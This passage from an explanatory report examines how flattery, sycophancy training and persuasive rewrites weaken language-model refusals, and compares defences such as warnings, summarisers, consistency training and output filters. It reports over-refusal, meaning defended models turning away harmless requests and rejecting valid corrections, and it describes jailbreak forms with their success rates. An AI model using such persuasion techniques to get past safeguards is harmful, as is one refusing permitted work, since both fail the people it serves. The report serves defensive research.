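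Supplying the feature during training recovered 17.6, 14.5 and 26.4 points of refusal under pressure. In the 35B-A3B model, that was about 95% of the loss. The improvement also holds among requests that both versions of a model, trained with and without the feature, refused when asked directly. Of the 221 such requests for the 9B model, the ordinary sycophantic version gave harmful help under pressure on 29 where the version trained with the feature did not, and the reverse happened on 2.

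### How can both results be true?

A simple model of refusal shows how sycophancy could matter under pressure and hardly at all without it:

$$\text{log-odds of refusal} = h + p\,(c - s).$$

Here $h$ is how strongly the request itself leads the model to refuse, and $p$ is 1 if the user adds pressure and 0 otherwise. Pressure can make a model more cautious, by an amount $c$, and more agreeable, by an amount $s$. In a direct request, $p$ is 0, so reducing $s$ has no effect.

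The 9B and 35B-A3B models fit this explanation well. In the base models, caution outweighed eagerness to please, so pressure increased refusals. Sycophancy training reversed that balance, and supplying the feature restored it. The 9B model is the clearest case, because supplying the feature raised refusals under pressure by 14.5 points while refusals of direct requests fell slightly.

The 2B model doesn't fit the pattern. Its 7-point fall in direct refusal came from a version trained at a dose of 5, but its recovery under pressure came from a version trained at a dose of 10. At the higher dose, direct refusal rose by 34 points, more than refusal under pressure did. This looks like a general increase in refusing, with no special protection against pressure. The researchers counted repetitive or unclear answers as neither refusals nor compliance, so some of the increase could come from the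 small model answering more coherently.

### Would ordinary training have the same effect?

The experiment provides fairly good evidence that training a model to be sycophantic can weaken its refusals under pressure. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary preference training, because Wang and colleagues deliberately trained for strong sycophancy. The trained 35B-A3B model gave excessive flattery or validation in 86% of its test answers. Preference training rewards accuracy and refusals as well as pleasantness, and probably has a much smaller effect.

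The experiment also started from base models, which presumably hadn't had the refusal training that released chat models get. That training might make refusals more robust, but a model that refuses more to begin with could also have a larger drop in refusals.

The sycophantic content may not have caused all of the damage, because training a model on harmless examples can also weaken its refusals. Ibrahim and colleagues addressed a similar problem by training cold models on the same conversations, but Wang and colleagues compared their sycophantic models with untrained ones. A model trained on the independent answers would have been a better control. The recovery results partly fill this gap, since those models were trained on the same sycophantic examples and were damaged less.

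The recovery in pressured refusal is a preliminary finding. Wang and colleagues describe the training recipes behind it as exploratory, and they tried many doses before settling on 10, 80 and 30 for the three models. They report results for random features on sycophancy and direct refusal, but not on pressured refusal. At strong doses in the 35B-A3B model, random features reduced sycophancy as much as the chosen feature did, so they might also have restored pressured refusal.

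The added text mixed social cues with instructions, so the models trained to please may simply have followed instructions more readily. Comparing responses to the same instruction with and without the praise would show whether the praise had an effect. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained would suit this test because they are much closer to the models companies release.

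## What makes models harder to persuade, and what does it cost?

Developers can try to make a model harder to persuade by changing its input, how they train it or what happens to its answers. In experiments, some changes to the input or the training cut the success rate of jailbreaks from well over half to a few percent. These changes usually also made the model less useful, more likely to refuse harmless requests or less likely to accept valid corrections. The experiments didn't measure flattery, rapport or in-group appeals separately, so they are only indirect evidence about those cues.

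### Warning the model or summarising the request

Zeng and colleagues tested several defences against their own persuasive rewrites, with up to ten trials per request. They left out filters that detect gibberish, because the rewrites read like ordinary text. Defences that made small random changes to the prompt barely helped. Paraphrasing the prompt or splitting its words into smaller pieces worked better, but GPT-4 still gave harmful answers to at least 60% of the requests.

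The team then designed three defences against persuasion. The first was a warning in the system prompt (the developer's instructions that precede the conversation) telling the model that it was not easily persuaded and knew right from wrong. In the second, GPT-4 reduced each prompt to its core question, and the target model saw only that summary. The third used GPT-3.5 to write the summaries, after the team trained it on 50 harmless prompts and 50 persuasive rewrites paired with the plain requests behind them.

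The table gives the attack success rate on each model. The last column is GPT-4's score out of 10 on MT-bench, a test of how well a model answers ordinary questions.

| Defence | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's usefulness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Paraphrase | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| Split words | 24% | 62% | 76% | 8.75 |
| Warning | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
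| Summary by GPT-4 | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Summary by trained model | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

A good summary removes the persuasive wording from a harmful request, leaving something close to the plain version, which the model already refuses. But harmless requests also lose details when they are summarized, which is probably why GPT-4's usefulness fell by more than two points. For example, a model asked to write a polite email to a difficult landlord needs the details about the landlord.

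The trained summariser's 2% is close to a best case, because its training examples came from the same pool of 230 rewrites that had trained the attacker, and the attacker didn't adjust its rewrites to get past the defence. The summariser did generalise to some other attacks, blocking all 376 of the fictional scenes that had worked on Claude 2, although it had never trained on any. But Claude 2's usefulness score fell from 8.10 to 6.03.

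The warning seems to be a much better trade-off, since it lowered GPT-4's MT-bench score by only 0.12 points. The reduction in usefulness may be larger than that score suggests, because MT-bench consists mostly of ordinary questions and would not detect a rise in refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming. The warning also reduced the success of optimised gibberish strings on GPT-3.5 from 86% to zero. Zeng and colleagues suggest that such strings may work as a kind of persuasion. A simpler explanation is that the warning made GPT-3.5 more cautious about everything. Because these models are old, the results are more useful for comparing types of defence than for predicting how well any of them works now.

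### Training a model to ignore the added wording

A defence built into the model would leave the user's prompt unchanged. Reasoning before answering provides some protection, and Wang and colleagues had early success supplying a sycophancy feature during training. Consistency training, a more direct approach, teaches a model to respond to a prompt with added social or adversarial wording as it would to the plain prompt.

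Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions of consistency training on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four of its open Gemma models. Both versions pair a plain prompt with the same request wrapped in a cue that shouldn't change the answer, such as the user's opinion or a jailbreak.

The version that matches outputs has three steps:

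1. The model answers the plain prompt, and the researchers save the answer.
2. The researchers keep the pairs where the plain answer is a good one. For jailbreaks, they kept only requests that the model refused when plain and answered when wrapped, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.
3. They train the model to produce the saved answer when it sees the wrapped prompt.

Developers often reuse training answers written by people or older models. Here the model writes its own answers, so they match its current abilities and rules. When the researchers instead trained Gemini to be less sycophantic using answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

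The version that matches activations works on the model's internal processing before it starts to answer. If $h_{t,l}$ is the model's activations at position $t$ in the prompt and layer $l$, training tries to minimise

$$\text{average over } t \text{ and } l \text{ of } \left\lVert h_{t,l}(\text{wrapped}) - h^{\text{original}}_{t,l}(\text{plain}) \right\rVert^2.$$

The target activations come from the model before training and stay fixed, so the model can reduce the difference only by processing the wrapped prompt more like the plain one. The researchers compared activations only on the text shared at the end of both prompts, because training on every position made the models behave erratically.

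In a preliminary test, researchers gave Gemma 2 2B questions in which the user favoured a wrong answer, and replaced its activations with those from the plain version of each question. This raised the share of answers that avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%. Training the model to produce similar activations itself was less effective, at 64%.

### How well did consistency training work?

Matching outputs and matching activations reduced sycophancy about equally. On the four Gemma models, the share of answers that avoided the user's wrong suggestion rose by about 10 to 15 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.0%, so it had less room to improve. Its share rose to 89.2% with matched outputs and 86.7% with matched activations, while its accuracy on the same questions without a suggestion fell by 1.2 and 2.5 points, respectively.

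The versions differed much more on jailbreaks. The table shows the results for Gemini with reasoning switched off. ClearHarm and WildguardTest contain jailbreaks, so lower is better. XSTest and WildJailbreak contain harmless requests that look harmful, so higher is better.

| Training | ClearHarm: attack success | WildguardTest: attack success | XSTest: answered | WildJailbreak: answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
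| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Matched outputs | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Matched activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Preference for the plain answer | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Answers from an older Gemini | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Matching outputs stopped nearly all ClearHarm jailbreaks, but the model then refused about 27% of harmless WildJailbreak requests, up from 2%. Direct preference optimisation, which trained the model to prefer its answer to the plain request over its answer to the wrapped one, made it refuse even more of these harmless requests.

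This is a serious drawback, although most users would notice it less than the table suggests, because the harmless requests were written to resemble harmful ones. The two sets also contain only 86 and 105 prompts, so the rates have margins of error of up to about 10 points. Irpan and colleagues left out the harmless training examples that developers normally add to prevent over-refusal. They expect a suitable mix of training data to fix the problem, but they didn't test one.

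The last row of the table is some evidence against the idea that a model should always train on its own answers. Training on an older Gemini's answers blocked somewhat fewer jailbreaks but led to significantly fewer refusals on WildJailbreak. The older model was only one generation behind, so its answers may have been good enough to train on.

Matching activations worked much better on some models than on Gemini. On Gemma 2 27B, it cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 71.3% to 13.5% without increasing refusals of harmless requests. On Gemma 3 4B, the rate fell only from 88.8% to 72.4%. It would be the more attractive version if researchers could explain why it works well on some models and barely on others.

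The jailbreaks used in training included role-play, added strings and harmful requests hidden in long lists of harmless ones. Developers could train against flattery by pairing each request with a version that adds a compliment, much like the matched controls in the Wharton studies.

Developers have to decide which cues a model should ignore. A compliment is an easy case because it is almost no evidence of whether a request is safe. A claim to be a nurse is harder because it can be evidence of a harmless purpose. A model trained to ignore everything users reveal about themselves would be harder to manipulate, but it would also treat a nurse's question about overdoses like anyone else's.

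### What if the plain answer is already wrong?

Consistency training can't fix a model's bad answers to plain requests, because those are the answers it trains the model to copy. If a model gives out drug instructions when asked directly, the method would teach it to give them to flatterers as well. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by removing such cases from the training data, but that doesn't stop the model from answering the plain requests badly.

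In the 2026 Wharton study, models apparently complied more often with the plain drug question than with the version that included praise. Consistency training, which teaches a model to treat the two alike, would have raised compliance with the flattering prompts if used without a filter. Developers therefore need to get refusals of plain requests right before using consistency training to extend them to other wording.

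### When should a model change its mind?

A test that only measures resistance would give a perfect score to a model that never changes its answer. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) introduces DuET-PD, a test that also measures whether models accept valid corrections.

The test uses multiple-choice questions, some about professional knowledge and some about safety, where one option is the safe one. If the model's first answer is right, a simulated user argues for a wrong option over three turns. If the first answer is wrong, the user argues for the right one. The arguments use six of the techniques from Zeng and colleagues, including logic, evidence and emotional appeals, or simply repeat the claim. Two rates summarise the result:

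$$\text{gullibility} = \frac{\text{right answers abandoned}}{\text{right answers at the start}}, \qquad \text{receptiveness} = \frac{\text{wrong answers corrected}}{\text{wrong answers at the start}}.$$

A good model has low gullibility, meaning it rarely abandons right answers under persuasion, and high receptiveness, meaning it readily corrects wrong ones. On knowledge questions, GPT-4o abandoned 51% of its right answers and corrected 85% of its wrong ones. On safety questions, it abandoned only 12% of its right answers but also corrected only 26% of its wrong ones.

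In tests by Tan and colleagues, GPT-4o initially answered 55.85% of the knowledge questions correctly, and after misleading persuasion it still had 27.32% of all the questions right. It therefore kept about 49% of its correct answers, since $0.5585 \times 0.4892 \approx 0.273$. Tan and colleagues write that it kept its correct position on only 27.32% of the questions, which makes the loss sound larger than it was, but losing half of its correct answers is still a serious weakness.

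Across seven open models, simple repetition changed 76% of right answers, at least as many as any of the six persuasion techniques. But on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, evidence worked about 9 points better than repetition. Teaching a small model to recognise persuasion techniques would leave much of the problem unsolved, because a user can often change its answer with a bare assertion.

### Training for both resistance and openness

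The researchers then tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B, which accepted almost anything it was told about the knowledge questions. They used a system prompt urging caution and two kinds of preference training. "Resist" training rewarded rebuttals of misleading arguments. Holistic DPO (direct preference optimisation) also rewarded accepting valid corrections. GPT-4o mini generated the model replies for both kinds of training.

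| Defence | Knowledge: gullibility | Knowledge: receptiveness | Safety: gullibility | Safety: receptiveness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Cautious prompt | 94.8% | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.3% |
| Resist training | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Holistic DPO | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

Resist training made the model much less gullible, but the model then accepted only 1.2% of valid corrections on safety questions, or about 4 of 329 conversations. It had learned to reject arguments largely regardless of whether they were right. A model that treats refusals this way would almost never reconsider one, even after the user had cleared up a misunderstanding.

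Holistic DPO taught the model to tell good arguments from bad ones, at least on safety questions. Before training, misleading arguments changed its answer more often than valid ones, by about 23 points, but afterwards valid arguments changed it more often, by 56 points. On knowledge questions the gap only rose from 2 points to 16, and the model still abandoned nearly three-quarters of its correct answers.

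This difference makes sense because the misleading and valid messages had the same form. Each asserted that an option was correct and argued for it, so a model needs some knowledge of its own to tell them apart. Llama initially got only 37% of the knowledge questions right. Recognising the safe option is probably easier to learn, and training raised the model's initial accuracy on safety questions from 72% to 89%.

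That higher starting point also contributes to the paper's main result, a rise in safety accuracy under misleading persuasion from 4.21% to 76.54%. The receptiveness figure for safety is less certain than the others because the trained model started with only about 52 wrong answers to correct. The test questions were new, but the arguments used the same techniques as the training examples, so the model might do worse against unfamiliar techniques.

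The cautious prompt had almost no effect on the knowledge questions, but the similar warning from Zeng and colleagues cut attack success on GPT-3.5 from 94% to 12%. The models and tasks were different, but the results suggest that a warning that helps one model may not help another.

When a model refuses a request, a true explanation of why the request is harmless is the equivalent of a valid correction. DuET-PD doesn't test how models respond to such explanations, because its safety questions ask the model to choose the safe option, not to decide whether to help someone. But DuET-PD does show why a compliance rate alone can't establish that a defence is good.

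### Checking the answer instead of the request

A separate program can also reduce the effect of persuasion by checking the answer before the user sees it. Instructions for making a dangerous drug contain much the same chemistry whether the user was charming or rude, so the user's phrasing affects this check less than it affects the model's own decision to refuse.

Filters that check only the request are more vulnerable to persuasion attacks. Llama Guard 3, for example, missed most of the successful persuasion prompts in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

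Checking the whole conversation helps against rapport, where each message may look innocent by itself. It can reveal that the answers to a series of friendly chemistry questions would together form a recipe. Checking across conversations can also show that the same account has tried dozens of versions of a request.

An answer check helps even if it is imperfect, because a successful attack has to get past both layers:

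$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{model complies}) \times P(\text{check misses} \mid \text{model complies}).$$

If the model complies with 10% of attempts and a check on its answers misses 10% of the harmful ones, 1% of attempts succeed. The benefit is smaller if the wording that persuades the model also gets past the check. That could happen if the check is a language model that reads the friendly conversation along with the answer. Showing it only the answer would avoid this, but would also hide context it may need to judge whether the answer was appropriate.

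Output checks work best for information that almost no user should get. They help less when an answer is harmful only if certain people get it, such as a list of dangerous drug interactions, because the text is the same whoever receives it.

OpenAI combines several of these layers for GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026. The model itself refuses harmful requests, classifiers check for misuse, and further detection runs offline. OpenAI also improved how Astra's safeguards use context from other conversations. For GPT-5.6, the company had already added classifiers that read the model's activations for signs of cyberattacks. Similar classifiers could work well against persuasion attacks, since Zhao and colleagues found that the network often still represented a request as harmful after persuasion had worked.

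### How do current models perform?

System cards, the reports developers publish about a model's safety tests, suggest that resistance to jailbreaks is improving, though not with every release. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, OpenAI also describes Astra as significantly more robust over longer interactions, and credits new training techniques.

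A 91.5% refusal rate is good for a single attempt, but an attacker who makes ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Even if the true chance of success is lower, the safeguards around the model are still needed.

Anthropic's results for its 2026 models are more mixed:

- Claude Sonnet 5 performed about as well overall as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had updated its multi-turn tests to reflect changes in how attackers behave.
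- Claude Opus 5 combined high rates of harmless answers to single harmful requests with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, according to Anthropic. In multi-turn tests it was in line with Opus 4.8, but its answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than they should have been.
- Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. However, Anthropic found that it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Its multi-turn results were about the same as those of Mythos 5.

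Opus 5's results are encouraging because they show that a model can reliably refuse harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones. Mythos 5.1's results show that a model with a low over-refusal rate may still fail to refuse harmful requests reliably, and that a newer model can be worse in one respect than its predecessor. These broad tests don't measure how much social pressure contributed to any failure.

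System prompts still help current models. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions from claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, than with no system prompt, in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Businesses that build products on the same model may not include such instructions, so the model could be less cautious in those products.

### What does this cost ordinary users?

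A defence that treats friendliness as a warning sign hurts polite and friendly users most. In the earlier example, 25% of harmful users and 20% of harmless ones praise the model. If 100 of 1,000 users are harmful, refusing to answer anyone who praises the model would stop 25 of them and turn away 180 of the 900 harmless users. Harmful users could also avoid the rule by no longer giving compliments.

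A model should ignore praise when it decides whether to help, which is what consistency training aims for. The model can still thank the user.

Filters for dangerous content also make mistakes, and because attackers are rare, most people they flag may be innocent. If one session in 1,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of other sessions, about 91% of the sessions it flags are harmless.

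Developers can make those mistakes less disruptive. When the filters on Claude Fable 5 detect a possible cybersecurity or biology risk, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of sessions never switched models. It also describes the filters as apparently quite sensitive and potentially frustrating. That figure doesn't show how many of the remaining sessions were false alarms, but a user who triggers a false alarm still gets an answer. Anthropic judges that the cybersecurity safeguards are extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

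Attackers can make the same claims about their work as people who tell the truth, so a model that resists false claims more firmly can do less for honest users.

Checking identity outside the conversation avoids part of this conflict. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that the company offers with two levels of protection. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations can apply for access to Mythos. An approved laboratory no longer has to persuade the model that its work is legitimate. But a nurse with a single urgent question is unlikely to apply, and still depends on how the model judges an explanation it can't check.
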